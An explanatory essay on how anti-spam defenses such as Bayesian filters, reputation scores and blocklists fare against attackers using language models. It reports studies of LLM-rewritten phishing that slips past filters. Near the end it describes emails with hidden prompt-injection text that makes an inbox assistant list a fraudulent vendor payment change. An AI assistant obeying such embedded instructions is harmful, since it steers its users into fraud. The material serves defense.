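# What two decades of anti-spam and anti-bot defense predict about defending against AI social engineering

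## How a social engineering attack works, and what a defense against it can rest on

Social engineering means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information, rather than breaking into software. Since about 2002, email providers, websites, social networks and banks have built defenses against it and against spam, bots and fake accounts, which use many of the same methods. Nearly all of those defenses faced attackers who were either people with limited time or simple programs with no grasp of language. An attacker using a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write and converse fluently, has neither limitation. Whether an old defense still works against such an attacker depends on what the defense relied on.

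Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging, mostly by email. Much of it is advertising from senders who only want a sale. Phishing is a deceptive message sent to many people by email, text message or phone call. It asks for a password, a card number or a payment, usually in the name of a company the recipients trust. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular target, for example by mentioning the right colleague or invoice. In business email compromise, or BEC, the attacker poses as a colleague, manager or supplier to redirect a payment or obtain data. The attacker may break into the real person's mailbox and write from there, or may just imitate the address. A BEC message may need only new wire instructions, with no link or attachment.

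A bot is a program that automates actions a website expects a person to take, such as opening an account or posting a comment. (A botnet is a group of computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge, and often uses to send spam.) An LLM agent is a large language model that can use tools such as a browser or email and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. An ordinary bot follows a script and tends to fail when the page changes, while an agent can read the changed page and work out what to do next.

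### What online fraud costs, and AI's unknown share

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers the 1,008,597 complaints that the public filed with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Losses totaled $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Internet fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that.

Losses per complaint differ widely between kinds of attack. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, with losses of $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. BEC drew 24,768 complaints, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Part of this gap probably comes from how the FBI classifies complaints. It gives each one a single crime type, so a stolen password that led to a fraudulent wire transfer may well be counted as BEC.

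The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for the same year, with $15.9 billion in losses. Its database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice. Both totals also leave out unreported losses. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency has estimated that consumers could have lost as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, compared with about $12 billion reported.

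How much AI contributes to these attacks is almost unknown. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the total. But a complaint counts as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI, so the figure includes only cases where victims noticed or suspected AI and reported it. Someone who falls for a well-written email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. In BEC, where plausible writing matters a lot, only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mention AI.

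AI-related losses are largest in investment fraud, where they make up $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost. The FBI describes the difference as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize" how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the figures don't demonstrate it, because the same difference would appear if most investment scammers still worked without AI. Victims can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a fraud that people carried out without it.

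The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion and the cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). Each estimate is about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, so the AI estimate looks like the FBI's complaint-based figure scaled up by a general allowance for underreporting, without separate evidence about AI.

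Because the loss statistics can't show how much AI has changed fraud, we have to look at each part of an attack and what it costs the attacker.

### The stages of an attack

The FBI describes a case from March 2025 that contains all the parts of a social engineering attack. A senior citizen in Missouri was about to close on a property when they received an email, apparently from the title company (the firm that handles the transfer of ownership), with instructions to wire over $1.3 million to a bank account. The account belonged to the victim of an overpayment scam, in which a stranger sends a person money and tells them to keep part and pass on the rest. This second victim had been told to send $1 million to an account in Hong Kong. Other victims' wires had come into the same account.

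The attacker had to choose a target, which required knowing who was about to send a large sum and to whom. The attacker then had to write a message that fit the occasion, get it into the buyer's inbox, and keep control of the accounts and servers that the operation ran on. The buyer had to act on the message. Finally, the attacker had to complete the cash-out, which turns a fraud's proceeds into money the attacker can spend. An LLM agent reduces the work in some of these steps more than in others.

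| Stage | What the attacker needs | What an LLM agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Names, roles, who pays whom and when | Much cheaper: an agent can read public pages or stolen mail and profile each target |
| Write or converse | Plausible text or speech, for as long as the deception takes | Much cheaper |
| Get delivered | A route past filters and blocklists | Partly cheaper: every message can be different, but the sending address still has a history |
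| Hold accounts and servers | Mailboxes, web domains, phone numbers, social profiles | Partly cheaper: an agent can fill in forms and keep profiles active, but domains and numbers still cost money |
| Obtain the credential or payment | The right action by the victim | Partly cheaper: an agent can answer doubts as they arise, but only a person can be talked round |
| Cash out | A bank account, a cryptocurrency wallet or a person to receive the money | Least changed |

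The evidence is most direct for writing and conversation. According to the FBI, investment scammers often use AI to quickly produce "thousands of conversations that appear different to each prospective victim". The FBI also describes synthetic social media profiles and cloned voices used to request wire payments. Before such tools, each conversation took up a person's working time.

Cash-out looks like the safest stage for defenders, because an attacker needs more than fluent prose to open a bank account. In the Missouri case, though, the attacker got the use of an account by deceiving its owner. That is also social engineering, and an agent could reduce the work of recruiting account owners this way. The bank's control over the account would not change.

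### The break-even condition

Most attackers want money, and an attack is worth repeating only if it brings in more than it costs. For an attack that works by sending messages, the condition is:

**d × r × V > c**

Here *d* is the share of messages delivered to a place where a person sees them, *r* is the share of delivered messages that produce a victim (or, for ordinary spam, a customer), *V* is what the attacker nets from each victim or customer, and *c* is the total cost of sending one message. *Spam is Back*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), stated the same condition from the defenders' side: to win, they must make sending a message cost more than its expected payoff.

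Old spam is a useful example because figures exist for two of the terms, response rate and cost. *A Plan for Spam*, by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), put the response rate at 15 per million at best, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalog. *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (Graham, 2002) cited a spammer who charged a flat $22,000 to mail a list of 250 million addresses. At that price, a merchant who hired the spammer paid $88 per million messages.

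Now suppose that every response is a sale and that the merchant clears $6 on each, a figure chosen only for illustration. If all 250 million messages arrive, the merchant makes 3,750 sales, takes in $22,500, pays the spammer $22,000 and keeps $500. If a filter stops 3 percent of the messages, revenue falls to $21,825 and the merchant loses $175. The merchant breaks even when about 98 percent of the messages arrive.

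The result depends on the margin. If the same merchant makes $60 per sale instead of $6, the business loses money only when a filter stops more than about 90 percent of the messages. Graham was counting on filters at least that good. He calculated that stopping 95 percent of spam would cut spammers' revenue by a factor of 20, and he hoped that good enough filters would make them give up. Filters can also lower *r*, because a spammer who must avoid suspicious words has to write a duller pitch.

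Spammers got some relief as sending became cheaper. In *Spam is Back*, CITP gave this as the reason the volume of spam had doubled within months. Payoffs per message were probably falling, but costs were falling faster because spammers had begun to send from botnets, networks of other people's computers that they didn't pay for. In *The Economics of Spam*, Bruce Schneier (2008) called even one sale in ten million messages acceptable when sending is almost free. At the 2002 price of $88 per million messages, that sale would have had to bring in $880 to cover the cost of sending.

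An LLM agent matters most for attacks in which *c* used to be high. The average BEC loss of $123,000 is a rough estimate of *V*, though too high because the attacker doesn't keep everything the victim loses. If researching and writing to each target takes $50 of a skilled person's time, the attack breaks even when one delivered message in about 2,460 succeeds. If the cost falls to 50 cents, one in 246,000 is enough. Both costs are invented, but after any hundredfold drop, a defender relying on delivery alone would have to cut the delivered share to a hundredth of the level that used to suffice to bring the attacker back to break-even. Defenders can only reduce delivery so far, because stricter filters tend to produce more false positives, meaning legitimate messages, visitors or accounts that a defense wrongly blocks.

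### Attacker limitations and structural advantages

A defense can keep an attack unprofitable for two different reasons. One is an attacker limitation, meaning something that attackers could not do, or could do only with scarce human labor, and that the defense implicitly relied on. For example, advice to look out for clumsy grammar helped as long as many attackers wrote clumsily. It depended on that even if nobody had planned it that way.

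The other is a structural advantage, something the defender has because of its position, such as a view of all the traffic, control of a scarce resource or a cryptographic proof of identity. Better writing or reasoning by the attacker does not remove it. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon fell for a BEC message and wired over $6 million to the same bank account as in the Missouri case. The recipient bank had already frozen that account after the March complaint. It queried the transfer with the sending bank, which was able to recall the money, as the FBI recounts. A flawless email would have led to the same outcome, because the bank was looking at the account number and not at the email.

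To tell whether a defense rests on a limitation of the attacker, one can ask what it would still force the attacker to spend or reveal if they could write, see and talk as well as a skilled person at almost no cost. If the answer is "nothing", the defense rests on such a limitation.

To receive a stolen bank transfer, an attacker must reveal an account number at a real bank and, once the bank freezes that account, must pay for another. Some attackers already spread this risk. According to the FBI, thefts from hijacked bank accounts can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. Freezing accounts also has limited reach. In 2025 the FBI's process for freezing stolen funds covered 3,900 incidents and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent, while total reported losses to online fraud were $17.7 billion. The process also depends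 on the victim noticing the theft quickly and filing a complaint.

Many defenses combine a structural advantage with a protection that works only while attackers lack some ability. For example, a clerk who receives new bank details for a supplier by email might phone the supplier on the number already on file, and pay only after recognizing the voice. Recognizing the voice protected the clerk only while attackers could not imitate it, and voice cloning lets them do so. Calling the number on file is a structural advantage, because the clerk chooses where the call goes. An attacker can still try to persuade the phone company to move the number to another SIM card, but that means deceiving a second organization. If the clerk instead takes an incoming call from someone claiming to be the supplier, the procedure feels much the same, but the structural advantage is lost because the clerk no longer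 chooses whom the call connects to.

A less obvious mixture is a defense that charges attackers a real price, but one that was high enough only because attackers were inefficient. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a usable account costs $1 and that a scammer typing by hand earns 50 cents from each account before the platform closes it. The price keeps that scammer out. An agent that holds conversations around the clock might earn $5 from the same account, so the $1 price would not deter a scammer who uses one. The platform has as much control over accounts as before, but it would have to raise the price or close accounts sooner to get the same protection.

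## Filters that read the message

A mail provider can reduce how much spam people see by having a program read each message and set aside the suspicious ones. The first such programs followed handwritten rules, such as blocking any message that opens with "Dear Friend". Graham wrote rules like this for about six months before he tried anything else. Simple rules did well, and looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7 percent of his spam, along with 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch. As he made the rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate mail, and he thought most users would find losing a legitimate message about ten times worse than receiving a piece of spam.

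SpamAssassin, an open-source filter that many mail servers still run, adds up points for suspicious features and flags messages that score too high. Graham complained that nobody knew what a point meant, not even the developer who had to decide how many points the word "sex" should add.

### Graham's algorithm

His alternative was to count words in real mail and calculate a probability. Programmers call this Bayesian filtering, after Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. Graham's 2002 version works like this:

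1. Collect two sets of mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages. Graham had about 4,000 of each.
2. Split every message into tokens, which are mostly words. Include the headers, the lines that record a message's sender, route and software.
3. Give each token a spam probability *p*. If it occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones, then **p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)**, where each ratio counts as at most 1. Doubling *g* makes false positives less likely. Keep *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and use 0.4 for a token that is new or very rare.
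4. When a message arrives, pick the fifteen tokens whose *p* is farthest from 0.5.
5. Combine them with **P = ∏p / (∏p + ∏(1−p))**, where ∏ means multiplying the fifteen values together.
6. Treat the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9.

For instance, a token that occurs 400 times in 4,000 spam messages and 20 times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91.

The formula treats tokens as independent, which they aren't. A message that mentions lenders is likely to mention mortgages too, so the filter counts nearly the same evidence twice, and *P* is usually very close to 0 or 1. This did little harm in practice. Graham found so few messages in the middle of the range that the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

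The counts also revealed signs that a rule writer would probably have missed. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red, was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic word. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was a strong sign that a message was legitimate, because Graham's correspondents often mentioned it and spammers never did.

The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. A few months later, Graham reported in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that an improved version had missed 4 of about 1,750 spams in a month. By then he had found five false positives among about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06 percent, a figure he didn't trust because the sample was so small. Pantel and Lin had published a Bayesian filter in 1998 that caught only 92 percent of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16 percent of legitimate mail. Graham thought their filter did worse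 mainly because it ignored the headers.

All of Graham's numbers come from one person's mail, which fit his aim of giving every user a filter trained on their own messages. *Spam filter analysis*, a comparison from 2004, found that Bayesian filters did drastically worse when one filter served all of an internet provider's customers. For single users, the best of them, Bogofilter, caught more than 75 percent of spam in every simulation with almost no false positives, which is respectable but far below Graham's 99.5 percent.

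Graham also favored personal filters because spammers can't test their mail against a million private filters that all have different word counts. With a shared filter, a spammer can test drafts against a copy until one gets through, and one company was already offering to run customers' mail through SpamAssassin.

### What a spammer would have to change

*So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) lists the probabilities in Graham's filter for three words that a mortgage spam can hardly avoid: "mortgage" (0.9995), "lenders" (0.9862) and "refinance" (0.9612). Their product is about 0.947. The product of their complements, 0.0005, 0.0138 and 0.0388, is about 0.00000027. So *P* is 0.947 / (0.947 + 0.00000027), which is almost exactly 1.

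Now suppose the spammer finds three substitutes that the filter has never encountered. Each counts as 0.4, so *P* is 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.216), or about 0.23, and the message passes. (The other twelve tokens are left out here. If they all stand at 0.5, they cancel out of the formula.)

The table adds two variations, using the highest and lowest values that the 2002 filter allowed.

| Telling tokens in the message | P | Result |
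|---|---|---|
| "mortgage", "lenders", "refinance" | 0.9999997 | Blocked |
| Three unseen words at 0.4 | 0.23 | Delivered |
| Three unseen words at 0.4, and a link to a known spam site at 0.99 | 0.97 | Blocked |
| "mortgage", "lenders", "refinance", and three very innocent words at 0.01 | 0.78 | Delivered |

By August 2003 spammers were trying to add innocent words, as in the last row, but they did it badly. Most words picked at random from a dictionary had never appeared in Graham's mail, so his filter treated them as roughly neutral. Passages from books and news articles resembled neither spam nor his correspondence. To get past the filter this way, a spammer had to know which words were innocent for a particular recipient.

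Graham may have been too confident about this. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, concluded that attacks with added words are a real threat, especially when the attacker gets some feedback about which messages arrive and can use it to find effective words. Graham's own results also suggest this. Two of the four spams his filter missed in that month of testing happened to use words common in his legitimate mail, and the filter had trouble with Bulgarian companies offering programming services because he was a programmer. An LLM agent that looks up a target's job and colleagues before writing will include such words without trying to evade the filter.

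Spammers who tried to hide suspicious words made their messages easier to detect. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because legitimate senders never spell it that way. Splitting words with spaces failed for the same reason. Sending the text as an image also failed, because the message then needed a link and HTML code that were signs of spam.

The remaining strategy was to rewrite the message in less spammy language, which Graham thought was the only one likely to succeed. But people had to do the rewriting, because the software that sent spam could insert random words or misspell them but couldn't rephrase a sales pitch. "It would take AI to do that," Graham wrote. A few capable programmers wrote the software, while many less capable people wrote the spam itself. Graham had identified exactly the attacker limitation his defense depended on, which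 designers of defenses rarely do.

He also predicted that spammers would end up sending a line or two of neutral text with a link to a website that made the sales pitch. He called this "spam of the future", and by August 2003 it made up most of the 0.3 percent of spam that his filter missed. If the spammer was careful with the headers and used a fresh link, the text contained nothing a filter could use to identify it as spam. Spammers and defenders have been fighting over links ever since. Graham still found the trend encouraging, because spammers lose customers with each extra click and a bland message attracts fewer of them.

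Spammers selling pills get fewer responses when they make their messages bland enough to pass a filter, but someone impersonating a colleague doesn't have this problem, because the message is supposed to be bland. Personalization by an LLM can also raise the response rate. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that it almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing.

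### Experiments with rewriting

Two experiments from 2024 tested Graham's prediction about rewriting, using models that are now obsolete. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) took messages that SpamAssassin had correctly flagged, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo make them less aggressive and less spam-like while keeping the links, and ran the new versions through the filter.

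Josten and Weis's headline result is that SpamAssassin let through 73.7 percent of the rewritten spam. But this figure comes from 137 messages whose headers they had cut to a bare minimum, which left the filter with very little evidence. Even before any rewriting, SpamAssassin had missed 91 percent of the spam in this stripped-down form. When the researchers left the original headers almost intact, only 107 of 1,135 rewritten messages (9.4 percent) got through.

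Swapping suspicious words for milder ones from a prepared list worked for only 6 of 1,457 messages, or 0.4 percent. So Graham was right that rewriting would succeed where word substitution failed, and that filters would still catch most spam by its headers, regardless of the text. It is less clear how well the exact numbers generalize, because the spam was about 20 years old and SpamAssassin ran with its default settings, without the training on one person's mail that Graham recommended.

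Rewriting a message cost 0.17 cents. Rewriting it for every recipient would have cost $1,700 per million messages, about 19 times what the bulk mailer of 2002 charged to send them. Rewriting it once for every thousand recipients would have added only $1.70 per million.

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, also tested two commercial filters, Gmail's and one from Proofpoint, an email security company. They had GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing messages twice, once with a simple instruction to keep the request but drop urgency, deadlines and sums of money, and once with that instruction plus three examples of successful rewrites. The sender stayed the same throughout. The table shows how many of the 600 each filter missed.

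| Filter | Original messages | Rewritten on a simple instruction | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |

Gmail missed about ten times as many messages, though it still caught four in five. The test can't have been much like ordinary use, because Gmail also flagged 27 of the 600 legitimate messages, and few people would put up with a filter that hid 4.5 percent of their real mail. On a second set, of 400 advance-fee frauds, Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 after the simple instruction and 51 with examples, so adding examples hardly raised the number missed.

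Afane and colleagues also partly remedied the problem by training three older kinds of classifier on LLM-rewritten phishing. Accuracy against such messages rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, to 94.4 percent for the best classifier. Graham had hoped for something like this when he said that statistical filters evolve with the spam. But a filter trained on one model's rewriting may not work against another's.

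More recent evidence suggests that it often can't. *SoK*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues that was revised in 2026, tested ten published detectors on phishing written by people and by several LLMs. Nine of the ten did worse on the LLM-written phishing. The best of them, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Differences between the datasets may explain some of that drop.

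A cleaner comparison started from the same 1,600 phishing messages and changed only how they were rewritten. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly replaced words with synonyms, and 0.46 when an LLM could rewrite freely. The freely rewritten messages it missed served the same purpose but contained fewer explicit cues, such as urgency or a request to log in.

The choice of detection model also mattered. SecureNet caught 7.4 percent of the phishing written by a DeepSeek model, while XGBoost, an older style of classifier, caught 87.8 percent. Yet both scored about 0.20 overall on that set, so XGBoost must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

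This is a reason to be wary of the accuracy figures that developers give for their own detectors. According to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), the developers of one detector, built on the language model T5, reported a success rate of 98.96 percent against LLM-written phishing. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, what appears to be the same detector scored −0.04. That benchmark mostly tested text classifiers without the sending history that a deployed filter can use, so it is better evidence of how well detectors classify text than of how well inboxes are protected.

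### How much malicious mail AI writes

Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda examined real malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025 to find out what attackers were doing in practice, since laboratory rewriting shows only what they could do. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the method.

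Nobody can tell for certain from reading an email whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the team assumed that people had written practically everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector flagged one of those older messages as AI-written, it was almost certainly wrong. The team could therefore measure how often each detector made this mistake and allow for it.

By a deliberately cautious estimate, LLMs had written at least 51 percent of the spam and 14 percent of the BEC messages in the collection by April 2025. These messages were more formal than those people wrote and had fewer grammatical errors, but they were no more or less urgent. Some of the spam consisted of reworded versions of one message, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording worked best. Columbia Engineering quotes Hao as saying that attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality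 of their emails and had not changed their strategies.

The study covered only messages that Barracuda had already detected. If LLM-written spam slips past filters more often than other spam, it made up more than 51 percent of all spam sent. The results are slightly reassuring for defenders because a filter evidently caught a very large amount of LLM-written spam, but the study can't show how much the filter missed. The low figure for BEC is especially hard to interpret because well-written BEC messages with no link are among the hardest to catch, and so among the least likely to be in the sample.

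A filter that blocked all LLM-written email would block legitimate messages too, because many honest people now write their email with AI. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* argues that AI authorship is a poor sign of malice because most AI-written content is benign.

By October 2026 the variants had become more elaborate. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote to more than 30 real estate agents at one company. Every message came from a different account, asked about a different property and used different words. In one thread, the attacker sent an inquiry at 2:58 a.m. and a meeting invitation 13 minutes later. Every thread ended with a request to join a video meeting through a link that led somewhere else. The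 messages resemble the spam of the future that Graham described, except that a conversation comes before the link.

Proofpoint, which sells filters, concludes that filters should focus more on what a message is trying to get the recipient to do and less on whether it looks unusual. That seems right but incomplete, because an invitation to a video meeting is a very ordinary request. The campaign was recognizable because 30 unrelated strangers all wanted the same thing. Detecting that pattern requires the structural advantage of seeing many mailboxes.

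### Filters built on language models

Graham used statistics as a substitute for a reader. He remarked that a person hired to go through your mail and throw out the spam would have little trouble, and he wondered how much of this a program could do "short of AI". Defenders can now use AI to read the messages.

An early example is *ChatSpamDetector* (2024), which passed a message's text and headers to GPT-4 and had it explain its verdict. GPT-4 spotted a sender's address that used a Cyrillic letter for the first "p" in "Paypal", and it could recognize manipulation in messages that didn't impersonate any brand. Even so, the paper called the sender's address the most important factor in judging whether an email was authentic.

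*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding et al., 2026) tested five models as detectors. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97.25 percent accuracy on 381 emails with no false positives. That is a good result for a model from 2024, but 381 emails are too few to establish that false positives are rare. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 130 would have had about a 5 percent chance of blocking none of them.

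A much larger test gives a better idea of the trade-off. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025, updated 2026), Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray used an LLM to produce six variants of each of 3,300 real emails, for a total of 23,100 including the originals. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the emails into phishing, spam and valid mail, once with only the subject and body, and once with the sender, links and attachment names as well.

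| Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors | Text only | With sender, links and attachments |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing classified as valid | 33 | 13 |
| Valid mail classified as phishing | 398 | 215 |

Even with text alone, the model classified hardly any phishing as valid mail, and it was as accurate on the reworded messages as on the originals, or slightly more accurate. This is a real change from the filters of 2024. In one case, an old dataset listed a message as phishing, but Gemini classified it as valid once it had the extra data, and the message turned out to be a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

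The extra data removed nearly half of the false alarms, but the experiment probably overstates how much such data would help. An LLM generated most of the links and sender addresses, under a rule that phishing messages could only use invented or look-alike domains, but a real attacker can write from a colleague's hijacked mailbox, which has a genuine address.

False positives are still the bigger constraint. If about a third of the set was valid mail, the 215 false positives were nearly 3 percent of it. At that rate, someone who gets 100 legitimate messages a day would lose about three. Graham's filter lost six in 10,000 on his own mail. A provider can set the model to flag only messages it rates as very likely phishing, but then more phishing gets through.

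With ordinary spam, however, Gemini classified 4,930 messages as valid when given only their text, and the extra data made its performance worse. Toth and colleagues attribute this to the blurred boundary between spam and valid mail, since the same conference invitation can be spam to one person and welcome to another. Graham's answer had been to let each user define spam with a delete-as-spam button, which is just as necessary with a filter that understands messages better.

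LLMs can also help a filter without reading all the mail. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and sells email filtering, has used them to sort phishing messages that its filter had missed. Many of these messages turned out to imitate business-to-business sales pitches, so the company began to collect more examples of that kind.

One kind of fraudulent message, though, can't be identified from its text, however well a filter reads. Suppose a supplier changes banks and emails a customer the new account number. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox can send the same email with a different account number. A filter that flags the fraud based on its text will also flag the real notice. Telling them apart requires something outside the text, such as a call to the supplier's phone number on file.

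### Mail written for the machine

In 2003 Graham noticed spam padded with random text meant only to influence the filter. He called it chaff and said filters might eventually have to recognize and ignore it. Attackers now hide such text from the recipient. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* shows a fake PayPal email whose code contained the sentence "Great news, we've got your order" in letters one pixel high.

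The trick also works on some newer filters. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such messages since April 2026, in a phishing campaign that offered gift cards and reward points. Generative AI makes the hidden text easy to produce and different every time. Barracuda recommends analyzing what the recipient would see on the screen. This is sound advice, because hidden text only helps the attacker if the filter reads something that the person doesn't.

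Hidden text can do more to a language model than to a word counter. Graham's filter only added up probabilities, so a hidden sentence could only change the total. A language model follows instructions, and it doesn't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those in the text it reads. Security researchers call the resulting attack prompt injection.

Even if the filter works well, an attacker may target an assistant that summarizes someone's inbox. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes messages Barracuda found that contained visible text for the person and hidden text for the assistant. In one, the hidden text was an instruction to add a priority task to the summary, asking the employee to change a vendor's payment details. An employee who would have distrusted the email might well act on the same request when it appears in their own assistant's to-do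 list.

Filters trained on ordinary phishing are poor at catching emails written to hijack AI email agents. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged only 5 to 9 percent of 120 such emails. One likely reason is that these emails don't ask a person for a password or a payment, so they lack the wording the classifiers were trained to detect.

Removing hidden text before the model reads a message helps, but attackers keep finding new ways to hide it, and malicious instructions can also be in plain view. Limiting what the assistant can do is safer. If it can summarize mail but can't send money or change a supplier's record, an attacker whose injection succeeds still has to deceive a person. Arntz quotes a developer who wants human sign-off on payments for this reason. Sign-off protects much less if the person relies on the assistant's summary when deciding.

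## Judging the sender instead of the message

When Gmail launched in 2004, it filtered spam with SpamAssassin. Google soon decided this wasn't good enough and built its own filter, which judged messages mainly by who sent them and later also by where their links led. Mike Hearn, who had spent about four and a half years on Gmail's anti-abuse team, describes how the filter developed in a mailing list post, *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014).

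According to Hearn, Gmail's engineers matched text patterns only as a last resort, because it was easy for spammers to randomize their text and for defenders to make mistakes. One pattern blocked mail from an Italian woman named Olivia Gradina, whose first and last names contain "viagra" when joined.

### Blocklists and reputation scores

An older way to judge senders was to share lists of the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) that spam came from. The best known of these blocklists come from the organization Spamhaus. Hearn thought blocklists worked better than text matching because a spammer can reword a message for free but has to buy a new address when the old one is listed.

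Blocklists also caused bitter disputes. People didn't agree on what spam was, many bulk mailers didn't think they were sending any, and the list operators acted as what Hearn called "judge, jury and executioner". Spammers got around the lists by sending from botnets, which gave them huge numbers of unlisted addresses. Defenders responded by listing whole ranges of home internet connections, which shouldn't be sending mail directly. Botnets still sent enormous amounts of spam, but Hearn called it the easiest kind to filter.

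Gmail's filter mostly scored domains, such as example.com, because they are harder to obtain than IP addresses and change less often. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006), by the filter's architect, describes the method, and *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarizes it for a mailing list.

The filter first had to work out which domain a message really came from, since anyone can put any address in the From line. A few domains had adopted SPF or DomainKeys, two early methods of authenticating senders. For the rest, Gmail guessed by checking whether the sending machine likely matched the domain. Together these methods identified the sender of 74 percent of legitimate mail and about 40 percent of spam.

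Each domain then received a reputation between 0 and 100. If users and the filter classified *n* of a domain's recent messages as legitimate and *s* as spam, its reputation was roughly **R = 100 × n / (n + s)**. A domain with a score of 70 sent spam about 30 percent of the time. Clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons counted for much more than the filter's classifications, so users could correct its mistakes.

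In the 2006 version, mail from domains that scored below about 5 went to the spam folder, and mail from domains that scored above about 80 went to the inbox. A statistical filter examined only the mail from domains in between. Most domains scored near the top or bottom, so for most senders the wording of a message did not affect where it went.

This also ended the arguments over definitions, because spam was now "whatever our users say spam is". Graham had wanted each user to define spam for their own filter, but Gmail pooled the reports, so one person's report helped protect everyone else.

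Pooled reports also have weaknesses. Most "not spam" votes were implicit, meaning that a user read a message and didn't report it. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen pointed out in *The War Against Spam* that if fewer than half the recipients report a new spam campaign, a filter that treats silence as approval will learn that the spam is legitimate. Spammers could also open Gmail accounts, send spam to themselves and mark it "Not Spam", which Hearn said did happen. A reputation system therefore depends on making fake accounts expensive.

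### Updating scores faster than spammers can move

Hearn argued that a filter has to let through mail from senders with no history, because otherwise there is no way to learn whether they send spam. Mail from every new domain is therefore delivered until the domain's score falls. The first version of Gmail's system calculated scores in batches, which took hours. Google eventually replaced it with one that updated them continuously.

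The figures from Graham's time show why a filter that took hours to react was too slow. Suppose again that a million delivered messages bring in 15 sales at $6 each, or $90, and that a new domain costs $10 and a botnet sends a million messages an hour for free. The spammer recovers the price of the domain after about 111,000 messages, which takes just under seven minutes. If the filter takes three hours to react, the spammer earns $270 from a $10 domain. If it takes three minutes, the spammer earns $4.50 and loses money. A cheaper domain or a faster botnet gives the filter less time to react, and Hearn thought that even a system that took three minutes would be too slow.

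Gmail also made it harder for spammers to start over. It calculated reputations for many features of a message, including the domains in its links, and let them affect each other. If a message from an unknown IP address contained a link with a bad reputation, the address got a bad reputation too, and vice versa. A spammer who bought new domains and addresses but forgot to change one small detail lost all of them at once. Google kept most of these features secret, so spammers couldn't be sure what they had to change.

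### The contest over links

Spammers and defenders came to fight mainly over links because spammers want to sell something. However they phrase the offer, the link has to take the customer to the shop. Hearn described how the fight went.

Spammers first used ordinary clickable links, and filters blocked any message containing a known bad one. Spammers then disguised their links and asked readers to reassemble them. Many readers couldn't or wouldn't do this, so spammers' profits fell.

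Next, spammers bought random domains in bulk. Names ending in .com were expensive, so they used cheaper endings such as .cc until all domains with those endings had a terrible reputation. The companies that sell domains also began to crack down, and spammers ran out of endings they could abuse.

Spammers began borrowing the reputation of other websites. They created blogs on services such as Blogspot and LiveJournal, and hid their links behind URL shorteners, which turn a long web address into a short one on the shortener's own domain. A filter couldn't block all of Blogspot without blocking many honest bloggers. Spammers also hacked ordinary websites, but this worked less well because few legitimate emails link to a typical small site, so it has no strong reputation to borrow.

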